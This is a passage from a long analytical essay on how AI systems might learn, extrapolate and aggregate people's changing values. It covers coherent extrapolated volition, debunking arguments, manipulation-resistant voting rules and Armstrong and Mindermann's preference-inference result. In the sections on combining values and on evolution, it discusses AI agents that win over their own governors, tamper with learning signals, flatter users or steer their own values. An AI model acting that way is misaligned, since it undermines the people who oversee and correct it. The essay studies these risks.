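After the AI applies reflection, Mara recommends reflection, and after it applies tradition, she recommends tradition. Repeating the question doesn't change either answer. Requiring a method to recommend itself rules out some methods, such as trusting a tradition that teaches everyone to think for themselves. But this test can't decide between reflection and tradition, and a cult's method of forming values would probably pass it too.

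The AI could use Mara's present opinion to break the tie. Suppose she favours reflection at odds of 3 to 2. Suppose also that each round of extrapolation squares the odds, because each new Mara is more confident in the method that shaped her. After three rounds, the odds are about 26 to 1 for reflection. If the AI had examined her after a week with her grandmother, when she leaned 3 to 2 towards tradition, it would have ended up at about 26 to 1 for tradition.

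Yudkowsky hopes that people with different values can still agree on a method, as two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to rely on experiments. A traditionalist may reply that "knew more, thought faster" is already the other side's method. She could find support in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), which rejects the idea of a hidden goal that AI should help humanity discover. It argues that people instead have the particular morality of their own culture.

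Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures could lead to different stable endpoints, and he doesn't mind as long as each is a nice place to live. That is sensible if everyone would find all of them nice, but Mara's two extrapolated selves would disagree even about the pig.

### Circularity, indeterminacy and passivity

One philosopher has long leaned towards the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of her would value it, but has set out three problems with it. Idealising people partly creates the values it should reveal, because their values are not stored in one place but spread across a tangle of desires, habits and beliefs. A simple robot that stored an instruction to make paperclips would be easy to idealise, since an engineer could add knowledge without changing the instruction.

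Choosing a procedure for idealising a person's opinions is circular. She could choose it using her present opinions, but these may be mistaken or in conflict, which is why they needed idealising. If she uses her idealised opinions instead, someone must first decide how to idealise them. A group would face the same problem if told to choose the best voting system by voting under the best voting system. Adding checks doesn't help much, because it is hard to say why ten copies of her should spend a thousand years on each step rather than a hundred copies spending a million.

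The result may also be *indeterminate*. Suppose a novel contains no false statements but turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would convert her too. Whether her ideal self is an egoist may depend on whether full information includes reading that novel, or on what she reads first.

A self with full information might also be very strange. The philosopher imagines one with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors and can't explain why. A world of happy puppies seems a safer choice, but the galactic self calls it a terrible mistake, and the philosopher can't tell whether to trust that self.

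These problems matter less if most reasonable extrapolation procedures give similar answers. People can recognise a bald man without knowing exactly how many hairs make the difference. Similarly, they don't need an exact procedure to judge that few plausible versions of anyone would want to devote their lives to torturing cats. This fits Yudkowsky's preference for vetoes, because procedures that give different answers about the best future may still rule out some of the same terrible ones.

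*Passivity* is a problem even if every procedure gives the same answer. Someone who already knows everything can still wonder what to do. Under the theory, she should do whatever she would choose if she knew everything, so she still has to choose. One of the philosopher's friends was distressed that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. The philosopher answers that his friend can reject that self. Ideal selves can give advice, but a person partly makes herself by deciding whose advice to take.

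An assistant that acts on Mara's extrapolated values takes that decision away from her. It could instead tell her what it expects her to conclude and let her respond. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence shouldn't do even this, because people who could consult their extrapolated selves might stop working out their own philosophies. He would prefer it to "shut up and help", mainly with emergencies. People would then do their own thinking, but they would live with decisions whose reasoning they never see.

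### Why correct people's wants at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why anyone who thinks that wanting things makes them good should look beyond what people want now. Someone who needs to know the time has a reason to change her watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on her watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Enoch argues that subjectivists have no similar reason to correct people's desires, because they think those desires determine what is good for people. They make corrections because actual desires give absurd results, but this suggests that they already have some other standard in mind.

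Sobel replies that the correction gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester lets her rinse her mouth between flavours, varies the order and makes sure she is equally hungry each time. The tester doesn't need to know which flavour should win. The precautions help the taster learn what each flavour is like, and her liking still decides which is best for her. Similarly, someone who wants a thing because she has a false picture of it doesn't quite want it. Enoch disputed this defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

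The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked how different its roles can be. Yudkowsky's conditions illustrate this. Sobel's reply gives a good reason to extrapolate what Mara would want if she knew what slaughterhouses are like, but no reason to remove Fred's hatred, since Fred may picture Steve's death quite accurately and still want it. Only Fred's wish to be a better man can justify removing the hatred.

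Sobel also acknowledges that there are some things no one can know about her options. A woman who has already kissed many people can't find out what it would be like for another kiss to be her first. If experience changes the person who has it, as Paul argued about parenthood, no single ideal self can sample all possible lives and compare them fairly.

### Does extrapolation need prediction?

The AI engineer who doubted that a meaningful baseline exists raises a practical objection to extrapolation. Imagining how people would change if they "had grown up farther together" seems to mean predicting how their culture would develop, and culture is probably chaotic, like the weather, meaning that small errors grow exponentially. The Lyapunov time is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. If it were ten years for human values, an AI that measured people's present values a thousand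 times more precisely could predict them only about 69 years further ahead, because errors would grow a thousandfold in that time.

Future values will also depend on discoveries that AIs make, and the engineer argues that no AI could predict these discoveries much faster than it could make them. At best, an AI could predict a rough range of possible values for the near future. The engineer concedes that this range might be easier to predict than the exact path, as climate is easier to predict than weather.

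However, extrapolation doesn't require forecasting what will actually happen. An AI can work out what Mara would think after studying the evidence on both sides without knowing who will win the next election, and Yudkowsky explicitly rejects future opinion as the standard. But the AI must still predict how her mind would respond to things she has never encountered, and if the order of the arguments affects her conclusions, her reflection may be chaotic too. Extrapolating a whole society that grows up together is much harder.

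Yudkowsky answers that the AI should predict only what is predictable. It might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated people would agree on something, without knowing what any particular person would think. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down. So chaos might leave the AI with no answer rather than a wrong one. Yudkowsky concedes that enough spread would defeat the whole proposal.

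A reader of the philosopher's essay suggested extrapolating in small steps instead, with the person at each step approving the next. An AI could extrapolate Mara's values a few months ahead, wait while she lives through those months, and then start again from who she has become. This needs much less foresight, but the assistant can influence her between steps. *Positive Alignment* (2026) goes further and doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to any coherent endpoint. It prefers immediate, practical goals and expects many different groups to pursue them.

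### Evolution as a test case

A short extrapolation can still change a great deal if one argument overturns many values at once. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that might do this. They ask the reader to imagine believing that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovering that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true, but the reader would no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to *evolutionary debunking arguments*, natural selection worked like the pill. It favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. Some of these arguments target particular values, such as the desire for retribution, and others target all of morality.

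Someone who knew more would know where her values came from, so an AI that extrapolates them can't ignore these arguments. But it might apply them too widely. According to one of them, people put humans above animals because of evolved tribal instincts. If Mara accepts it, she has a new reason to give up meat. But the same instincts may also explain her special concern for her friends and family. Dale and Saad warn that an AI could generalise from one case to the other. It might then extrapolate a Mara who cares no more about her sister than about a stranger.

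This seems to count as growth under Yudkowsky's test, because she has learned a fact and followed an argument. But the pill undermines the belief about baobabs only because there is a fact about where baobabs grow. If the only thing that makes values correct is what people would care about on reflection, then evolution's failure to track some further moral truth is not a defect, because there is no such truth to track.

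Dale and Saad reply that debunking can still matter on such a view, since people may drop a value on reflection once they learn its origin. That suggests asking whether the person herself would disown the value. A man might be ashamed to learn that his desire for revenge is left over from ancestral feuds. But a mother who learns that evolution gave her the capacity to love her baby is unlikely to love the baby less, and she isn't ignoring any evidence. A moral realist would instead ask whether the debunking argument is sound, which philosophers dispute.

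Who picks the arguments also matters. Dale and Saad worry that an AI could seek out debunking arguments that move its own values in a direction it prefers. Each update might look acceptable while the series led it far astray. An AI extrapolating Mara's values could do the same to hers by tracing her taste for meat to her ancestors' need for fat, or her pity for animals to instincts for raising children, and dropping whichever value was inconvenient. If the AI can get either result by choosing what to debunk, the change is corruption even if every argument is sound, as in the ten-minute conversation. To avoid this, it would have to examine the origins of both values by the same standard.

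Dale and Saad recommend that AIs err on the side of updating too little, because responding badly to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, with no chance that responding well would make a dangerous one safe. People can also correct excessive caution later. They suggest giving power to a group of AIs with different moral outlooks and letting it act only when most or all of them agree. If an argument converted only one member, the group would usually not act. In a slave-owning society, such a group might have been slow to accept the case against slavery. Its caution would have been tolerable only if abolitionists could still persuade people and overrule the group.

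## Combining the changing values of many people

An AI that serves a whole town needs a rule for combining its residents' values, which keep changing. A group of AIs uses one such rule when it acts only if most of its members agree. Serving a town is harder than serving one person because anyone who can change people's values can change the combined result without changing the rule.

Social media can influence many people at once. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw and shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised. Neither experiment measured lasting values.

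### Ten manipulated people and ten early reformers

Suppose a town council asks an AI whether school kitchens should stop serving meat. The AI asks 100 residents to rate how wrong it is to eat meat, from 0 to 10, and everyone says 2. A year later, 90 people still say 2 and 10 say 9. The mean has risen to (90 × 2 + 10 × 9) / 100 = 2.7, but the median is still 2.

If the company that sells plant-based meat produced the ten new ratings by tuning people's assistants, the median looks like the better rule. Each convert adds 0.07 to the mean, but the company would need 51 converts to raise the median to 9. Dropping the ten highest and ten lowest ratings before averaging also works and gives exactly 2.

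But suppose the ten residents read both sides and argued with their friends for months. The ratings are the same, so the median still doesn't move. A rule that uses only ratings must resist ten early reformers as much as ten manipulated people. And if the company does convert 51 people, the median will reflect their new ratings, and the other 49 won't be able to move it back.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) acknowledges that its method treats the majority opinion as correct and minority opinions as noise. The paper says this is often reasonable for removing toxic text, but inappropriate and potentially harmful where people are forming opinions.

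Other defences deal with dishonest answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback implicitly combines people's rankings by a Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher people rank it. A rater can therefore help her favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses this incentive to misreport. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a limit on how much a group can gain by manipulating the result, which rises with the group's share of the population. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares such defences to robust statistics, which protects estimates from bad data. But the company's converts report their views honestly, and each new convert increases their group's share and therefore its limit.

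Statistical robustness therefore can't replace judging how people came to their views. The AI needs to check this, for example by finding out whether the residents could have heard the other side, before it decides how much the ten new ratings should count.

### Moving the total without touching the rule

An organiser can change the combined result by choosing who judges which answers, without changing anyone's mind. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tends to call an AI's answers about health unsafe, and Bob, who is stricter about politics. Giving Alice the health answers and Bob the political ones produces more "unsafe" verdicts than the reverse, although both do the same amount of work and answer honestly.

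They tested this on existing judgments, using people's past answers to decide whose judgments of new items to include. On videos of road hazards, they could push a trained model's average rating up by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale or down by 3.5. On chatbot safety, the share of answers the model flagged as unsafe rose from 16% to 72% in one split of the data, but only from 0% to 5% in another.

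A governed AI may also try to influence the people who govern it. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) design a scheme in which people affected by an AI agent contribute a special currency to keep it running or to stop it. Each side's support is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Five supporters who give 4 each count for (5 × 2)² = 100, while one objector who gives 36 counts for only 36. This stops a rich minority from buying the result, but it rewards anyone who can win over many people slightly. If the agent charms a sixth person into giving 4, its support rises to 144. Chandra and colleagues call manipulation of the electorate by the agent the central open problem. As they note, the theory of public goods has no equivalent; a proposed public good, such as a bridge, can't influence the people deciding whether to fund it.

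*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that needs majority support for its policies. The elite can't change the majority rule, but it can pay to change how many people are on each side, with large shifts costing disproportionately more. If only 30% of people support the policy it wants now, it may raise support to 50%, where the model lets it choose either policy, but never further. It doesn't know which policy it will want later, and an evenly divided public is the cheapest to move again. With a single elite, cheaper persuasion through AI speeds up the drift towards an even split. If two rival elites alternate in power, each also has a reason to push opinion to where the other can't easily reverse it.

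As with Bob and Diana, the mathematics of this model is the same whether the elite is selfish or sincerely trying to persuade the public to support a better policy.

Letting each assistant serve its own user might avoid the problem. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* favours learning individual preferences, but warns that a system that knows someone's values, biases and weaknesses can use them to tailor its persuasion. The town would also still need one policy for its school kitchens.

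### A simulated society

People influence one another's values, so the views an AI combines are not independent. The full simulation by Tomašev and colleagues includes this influence among 1,000 people, each with an assistant. It represents their values as positions on 60 scales, 40 for values that matter across society and 20 for values specific to a community. Each scale also has a position that would best suit people's circumstances. This position drifts by 0.002 per step over 10,000 steps, and in some runs it also jumps suddenly.

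Under the default settings, a person's values change slightly at random at each step. They also move 5% of the way towards the average of her neighbours' values, 5% towards the best position as she learns from experience, and 10% towards her assistant's picture of her values. The assistant's updated picture combines 90% of its old picture with 10% of her current values. The researchers call the assistant's pull on her "alignment strength" because they assume that people trust an assistant more, and so let it influence them more, when it acts consistently on its picture of them.

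They varied this strength, the assistants' learning speed, the influence of neighbours and the size of the jumps. A stronger pull left people worse adapted to changing circumstances. The table applies their formulas for steady drift, with default settings for everything except the pull. The last column gives the pace of social change as a share of what outside forces alone would produce. It comes from an extension in which institutions follow public opinion, so people who lag behind also slow the change they are adapting to. It assumes that institutions respond at the same 5% rate at which people learn.

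| Strength of the assistant's pull | How far people trail their circumstances | Pace of social change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 50% |
| 0.1 (default) | 40 steps | 33% |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 14% |

People in the model have no reason to notice the longer lag, because they decide how much to use an assistant by how well its picture matches their own values, and the assistant is ten steps behind its user in every row. With the default drift, they use it over 99% of the time even when both are badly out of date. Sycophancy can hide larger mismatches. At a mismatch of 0.5, people use an honest assistant about 29% of the time, but they use one with a sycophancy score of 0.9 out of 1 about 88% of the time.

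The researchers also made the best positions jump by 0.8 and measured how long average well-being took to return to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer as the pull grew stronger, and much longer when the pull was above 0.25 and the assistants' learning rate was below 0.1.

Averaging the values of 1,000 people would cancel much of the random variation, but not a lag they all share. Tomašev and colleagues prove that influence between neighbours doesn't help either, because it has no effect on how the population's average moves when everyone faces the same circumstances. But it can matter which people lag. In a random network, freezing the assistants' pictures of 10% of people made the whole population track its circumstances 10% worse. The damage was much greater in a network where a few people had most of the connections and the frozen pictures were of those people.

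The model can also produce misleading agreement. Suppose the best positions for two communities are +1 and −1. With the default settings, contact between them pulls them to about +0.33 and −0.33, and stronger ties bring both closer to 0, which suits neither. Values chosen by developers can have a similar effect without contact. If assistants are drawn towards a neutral set of developer values as strongly as towards their users' values, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5. Assistants that train on one another's outputs can also converge while their users, who have never met, still disagree. An AI that consulted the assistants instead of their users would overestimate how much the users agree.

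Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening an assistant's pull on its user when her values are far from the best position, while making the assistant learn faster. Without faster learning, its outdated picture of her values would pull her back once she has adapted. But the assistant would have to know which values are best, and the researchers concede that in practice it would need some substitute measure.

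The researchers also acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones. If a propaganda campaign pulled everyone 5% of the way towards its goal at each step, the same equations would apply, and assistants with the default pull would delay the propaganda by 20 steps, just as they delay reform. They note that attachment to past values might protect people if society began to abandon human rights.

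### Whether to combine or extrapolate first

An AI could combine people's present values and then extrapolate the result, or extrapolate each person's values and then combine them. *CEV*, a forum post, argues for combining first. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way. Their ideologies matter more when they vote or give to charity, and most when they imagine redesigning the world. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) asks what people would want if they were more like the people they wish to be, which gives these distant ideals great weight, so the AI may find less agreement the further it extrapolates.

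One reader replied that people may cooperate more as they learn more, so extrapolating their values first could make agreement easier. Another doubted that similar behaviour reflects similar values, because social pressure changes how people act much faster than what they care about. A third suggested imagining how people would respond to living in particular situations, where abstract ideals would have less influence.

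The order could change what the town does. Suppose 60 of the 90 residents who rate eating meat 2 would rate it 8 after studying the evidence, and nobody else would change. If the AI extrapolates first, the median rises to 8. If it combines first, it has to extrapolate from a median of 2, without the individual beliefs and reasons that new evidence could change. It could imagine a typical resident who rates eating meat 2, but the result would depend on whether that resident resembled the 60 who would change their rating or the 30 who wouldn't.

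Combining people's values first also discards the information that separates reformers from manipulated people. If the AI examined each resident, it might find that the company's ten converts would return to 2 if they learned what the company had withheld, while ten reformers would stay at 9. The AI can't recover that difference from the median. This is a good reason to extrapolate each person's values first, at least far enough to correct for missing facts. The post's objection is stronger against longer extrapolations, where people's ideals can diverge more.

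### Compromise as a meta-rule

When people still disagree after extrapolation, Yudkowsky would consider how strong and settled their wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%, and blocking an agreement should be easier than creating one. This approach could give the ten reformers more influence than the median does, and could do the same for the company's converts if the company made them feel strongly enough.

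Yudkowsky would require compromise on ordinary rules but let the supporters of a position that wins strongly enough rewrite the rules for making rules, or meta-rules, so that such rules don't entrench the programmers' first attempt. "Compromise is itself a meta-rule", he explains, and people can hardly get rid of it if they have to compromise on how to do so.

Suppose the town's charter requires 90 of its 100 residents to approve any change to its rules. Eleven people can then block a change, including a change to the 90-person requirement, so a company that likes the current rules needs only eleven loyal converts to keep them. If 51 people could change the charter, the town could correct its mistakes more easily, but the company would need to win over 51 residents only once, because that majority could then raise the requirement to 90.

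A reader of *CEV* proposed extrapolating each community's values separately to avoid a single compromise. The reply was that this would make the division into communities permanent, even if people later learned something that made them regret it.

### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that AI should aim to satisfy humanity's combined preferences at all. The usual technical argument for doing so comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person and the AI satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everyone else does. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

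U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The weights w stay the same for every outcome. The formula does not depend on how people came to have their utility functions, so anyone who changes U₁ also changes U.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that people's utilities may not be comparable, that no planner could compute the best outcome for everyone, and that AI developers have little incentive to build an impartial system. People's answers can also address a narrower question than the one that matters. For example, most users might enjoy an AI that generates copyrighted stories, but that doesn't settle whether it should generate them. One could instead give copyright holders a veto.

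Their alternative is to negotiate norms for each AI's role. The town's residents could then disagree about meat and still agree that meal-planning assistants must reveal their sponsors and present both sides when asked. Such norms could protect the town better than the median would, because they would prevent much of the company's manipulation while leaving reformers free to persuade people.

But norms are less useful for identifying which existing views came from manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant lets people's values change in acceptable ways and doesn't manipulate them, but they admit that it isn't obvious where to draw the line. The company could also influence the people who negotiate the norms. The researchers suggest that when people can't agree, the AI should use norms those people would hypothetically agree to. The AI would then have to decide which version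 of each person to imagine negotiating, so it would still face the question of whose values to extrapolate.

### Richer models of values

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both AI systems and institutions use "thick" models of value, which include people's reasons as well as their rankings. In a ranking, the change from accepting slavery to rejecting it looks like any other change of taste. A thick model could show that more general principles of human dignity supported the change. Edelman and colleagues also hope such models will help distinguish values people have reconsidered from ones that have drifted under pressure or manipulation.

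They describe four ways to restrict what counts as a value:

- It must concern something that is part of living well, rather than a means to something else.
- It must have a connection to real practices, or to moral situations people have struggled with.
- It must serve a recognisable function, such as helping people across many different situations.
- It must improve on an earlier value, perhaps by correcting an omission or reconciling two values that conflict. Respect for the listener, for example, might explain when honesty should give way to tact.

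One existing method, Moral Graph Elicitation, uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. Some people who began by citing the Bible came to emphasise giving the girl a chance to consult trusted mentors. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and an algorithm uses these judgments to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value wasn't selected.

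This gives the town's ten reformers an opportunity that the median doesn't, because the other residents can recognise the reformers' value as wiser before adopting it themselves. The interview might also expose some manipulation. For example, a resident whose assistant flattered her might realise that she mainly cares about seeming morally deep.

The company's converts are harder to identify. They may sincerely say they pay attention to animal suffering, just as the reformers do. If neither group had thought much about animals before, the new concern corrects the same omission in both. Participants also judge which values are wiser, so a company that has influenced enough of them can influence the result. Whoever controls the interviewing model could also steer participants' answers. The 89% figure shows that people accepted the process, but they might also accept one that had subtly manipulated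 them. Edelman and colleagues list how to tell genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation as an open question.

Still, recording people's reasons gives an auditor somewhere to start, which a numerical rating alone does not. If a resident says she changed her mind because of conditions in slaughterhouses, the auditor can find out what she read, who chose it and what they left out.

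## Whether the rules for updating are as complex as the values themselves

An auditor who asks residents for their reasons still has to know which reasons count, and an AI doing the auditor's work needs that knowledge in a form it can apply. Each test proposed so far fits into a sentence or a formula, but uses terms such as "informed" and "baseline" that somebody has to define. How long would the rule be with all such terms defined?

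### The length of a description

Computer scientists measure this with *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object x. A very short program can print a million nines, but a program that prints a million digits rolled on a ten-sided die would almost certainly have to contain those digits. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, since a program in one language can begin with a translator for another.

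Arbital's *Complexity of value* argues that human values have no short description. If developers had to finish an AI's goals before switching it on, and the AI could learn nothing from people afterwards, any goals that led to acceptable results would need a large amount of code or data. The article starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, peace and adventure. Shortening the list by treating some items as means to others, such as freedom as a means to happiness, would lose some of what people value. A powerful AI that cared only about happiness wouldn't bother with freedom. It would make as many brains as possible and set them all to maximum happiness.

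Individual items on the list are complicated too. Suppose a developer asks an AI for worthwhile happiness. The AI suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When she rules that out, it suggests a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. She explains that friendships should be with real people, and the AI asks what makes a friendship good. Each of her answers adds something the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

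Arbital contrasts learning values with learning facts. Natural selection shaped people to find fruit and avoid snakes, and the same abilities later let them work out how the planets move, because factual reasoning has a compact core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well on three kinds of moral problem may still fail on a fourth.

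Arbital also argues that a typical string can't be shortened much, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. But values may be an exception, like tables of planetary positions, which are long but can be generated from a few laws. Better evidence that values are complex is that attempts to reduce them all to one, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction to pleasure, have kept failing.

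### Short rules with long answers

Even if values are complex, the rule for finding them might be short. A telephone directory is long, but "copy the directory in the hall" is not. Arbital therefore separates the complexity of values from the complexity of the smallest program that would get an advanced AI to learn them. In symbols,

K(V | W) ≤ K(m) + c

Here V is a full description of the values the AI should follow, and W is a full description of the world, including people's brains and histories. The rule m is a program that takes W and outputs V, and K(m) is its length. K(V | W) is the length of the shortest program that outputs V when given W. The constant c is the length of the few lines of code that feed W into m. The inequality holds because m and those lines together produce V from W, so the shortest program that does this can't be longer than they are.

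Suppose a full description of Mara's values takes a million bytes and m takes a thousand. Her assistant's developers then have to supply little more than a thousand bytes, and the assistant gets the rest from Mara. If her values change, W changes too, and the same m produces a new description of her values. The rule for updating is therefore part of m. Mara's five histories are five different versions of W, and m has to treat the history with the arguments differently from the one with the company.

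The main reason to expect a short m is that all the detail is already in human brains. People can't discuss a value unless something in their brains points to it, so developers need only specify where the AI should look and how it should interpret what it finds. Arbital also considers the narrower problem of identifying only a limited task, such as using nanotechnology to make one strawberry and then stopping, with few side effects, and says there is "no strong reason" to expect this to require a complex rule. That is weak support for a simple rule, but many everyday tasks are narrow in this way. For example, Mara's assistant can order next week's lentils without knowing what she would value after ten years of reflection.

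A short rule may also be useless in practice. Arbital describes a very simple hypothetical program that finds human values by re-running evolution, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembles humanity. The program would need an impossible amount of computing power, and running it would be an atrocity.

The first argument against a short m is that, according to Arbital, nobody has proposed satisfactory pseudocode for either version of the problem, even in principle. Some candidates let the AI tamper with the signal it learns from, and others work only on a small scale. For example, the rule "Something good just happened if the humans smiled" might work well in a laboratory, but it fails once an AI can produce smiles by other means.

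A deeper difficulty is that most proposals use words whose definitions depend partly on values. Take the rule "follow a change if Mara would keep it once she was informed". She can't learn everything, so the rule has to specify which facts are relevant. An animal campaigner would include the fact that pigs can solve puzzles, while a chef might include what a dish means to its region. Choosing between their lists requires a view of what matters, which is part of V. The developers could instead count any fact that would change her mind, but then fifty true, though one-sided, articles would qualify. They would have to forbid manipulation too, and define it. Each repair adds to m some of the detail that it was supposed to get from people.

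The AI could learn from people what "relevant" and "manipulate" mean, as a defender of short rules might suggest, but it would still need a method for learning this. Two methods can give opposite answers, and each method can be right by its own standard. "Trust your own reflection" and "trust your tradition" are about equally short, so brevity doesn't help in choosing between them.

### Why behaviour isn't enough

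Many value-learning methods use only people's behaviour, which is a small part of W. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI can't infer what people want from their behaviour just by preferring simple explanations. They assume that the AI already knows what a person would do in every situation, which they call her policy, π. They explain the policy with a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns R into actions and contains all her skill, ignorance and bias. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π.

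Without assumptions about how people turn their values into actions, every reward function fits their behavior. Someone who loses at chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and succeeded. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier result to show that the AI has no safe option, because whatever it does, some reward function it can't rule out makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

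Occam's razor, which here means choosing the pair with the shortest description, does not reliably rule out absurd pairs, because some of them are also very short. Suppose Mara avoids meat on principle but gives in to sausages at barbecues. The table lists one reasonable pair and three absurd ones. In the absurd pairs, R_π gives 1 point to whatever Mara does and 0 to everything else, and the greedy planner p_g picks the action that scores highest at that moment.

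| Pair | What Mara wants | How she pursues it | What an AI serving that want would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | To spare animals | Well, except near a barbecue | Help her resist sausages |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | She follows fixed habits | Nothing in particular |
| p_g and R_π | To do exactly what she does | Perfectly | Help her eat the sausages |
| −p_g and −R_π | To avoid everything she does | As badly as possible | Stop her from doing what she does |

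All four pairs predict the same behaviour. The absurd ones have short programs because a program for any fitting pair can be extended to produce them. The new program runs p on R to get π, then wraps π in a few lines of code. If the shortest fitting pair takes a million bits and the wrapping takes 200, none of the absurd pairs needs more than 1,000,200 bits.

If p and R fit Mara's behavior, so do −p and −R, where −p treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. This reversed pair is about as short as the original. An AI therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether Mara wants to spare animals or wants to harm them but consistently acts against that goal.

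These results assume a programming language in which the wrapping and the reversal are short. A language could be designed to express the reasonable pair in a single character, but that would build the answer into the language. Taking running time into account doesn't solve the problem either, though the proof then needs an extra assumption for two of the absurd pairs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is and why, for example, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle which choices are irrational, even though people disagree about this and some change their minds when a researcher argues with them.

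A critic of the paper replied that this argument would also count against physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions. An absurd alternative would pair an empty starting state with a law that lists everything that happens. Yet physicists use Occam's razor successfully. If the reasonable pair is the shortest way to generate Mara's behaviour, the absurd pairs are slightly longer, and even a small difference could matter a great deal. In the standard formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so twenty extra bits make it about a million times less likely.

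The critic is right that the conjecture is unproven, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't claim otherwise. But the reversed pair remains a problem, since "maximise R" and "minimise −R" are equally good starting points for a description. Physicists can also judge an explanation by its predictions, whereas all the pairs that fit Mara make the same predictions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a related distinction between treating people as having preferences to predict what they'll do and doing so to find out what to satisfy.

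The AI therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. People routinely judge one another's wants and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set will be enough. A defender of their argument was less hopeful, replying to the critic that two bits of information can exclude the three absurd pairs, but that slightly less absurd pairs then take their place. By the time developers have excluded those too, the defender argued, they have more or less described the reasonable pair by hand.

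Looking inside a person's head could help identify their values when their behaviour doesn't. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens would beat, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this hand the two aims are exact opposites, and her behaviour fits both. If Alice were a program, one could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this works only if the part labelled "card estimate" really estimates cards, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain. The result leaves room for a short m that uses brain data as well as behaviour, as long as m can interpret that data.

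The same ambiguity applies to manipulation. Mara's policy includes what she would do after reading the company's articles for a year. In one pair that fits this policy, she is rational throughout and now wants to spare animals. In another, her values haven't changed, but the company has taken over her planner. Both pairs predict every meal she orders, so we can't tell from her behaviour alone whether she changed her mind or the company overrode it.

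Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI overrides someone's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her policy does much worse by that function than it could have done. We can apply this definition only if we already have the right reward function. It also has no natural zero point, so an AI that fails to make Mara perfectly rational counts as overriding her too. They acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

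### The blanks in one proposal

Constructive Alignment is more explicit than most proposals about the assumptions it needs. Its five constraints fit in a few lines of mathematics, but Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave much of the constraints' content open. The table lists the main choices left open.

| What a developer must choose | Options or details that Kanwal and Tran mention | What it could decide for Mara |
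|---|---|---|
| Layers of preference | Wants, goals, identity and values, represented by scores, rankings or hidden variables | Whether love of her grandmother's stew is a craving or part of who she is |
| Measure of inner conflict | Differences in likely actions, scores, rankings or long-term plans | Whether months of doubt count as harm |
| Measure of later dissatisfaction | Which parts of the past count as revisable, and how to combine the layers | Whether resenting the company counts if she keeps her new view |
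| Distance between preference states | Several standard mathematical distances | How far she has moved |
| Tolerances | Limits on conflict, dissatisfaction, total influence and influence at any one time | How much change is too much |
| Baseline | Minimal intervention, or a human tutor in education | What she has moved away from |
| Measure of factual error | Scores for probabilities or forecasts, judged by a standard of evidence | Whether a one-sided picture of farms is an error |

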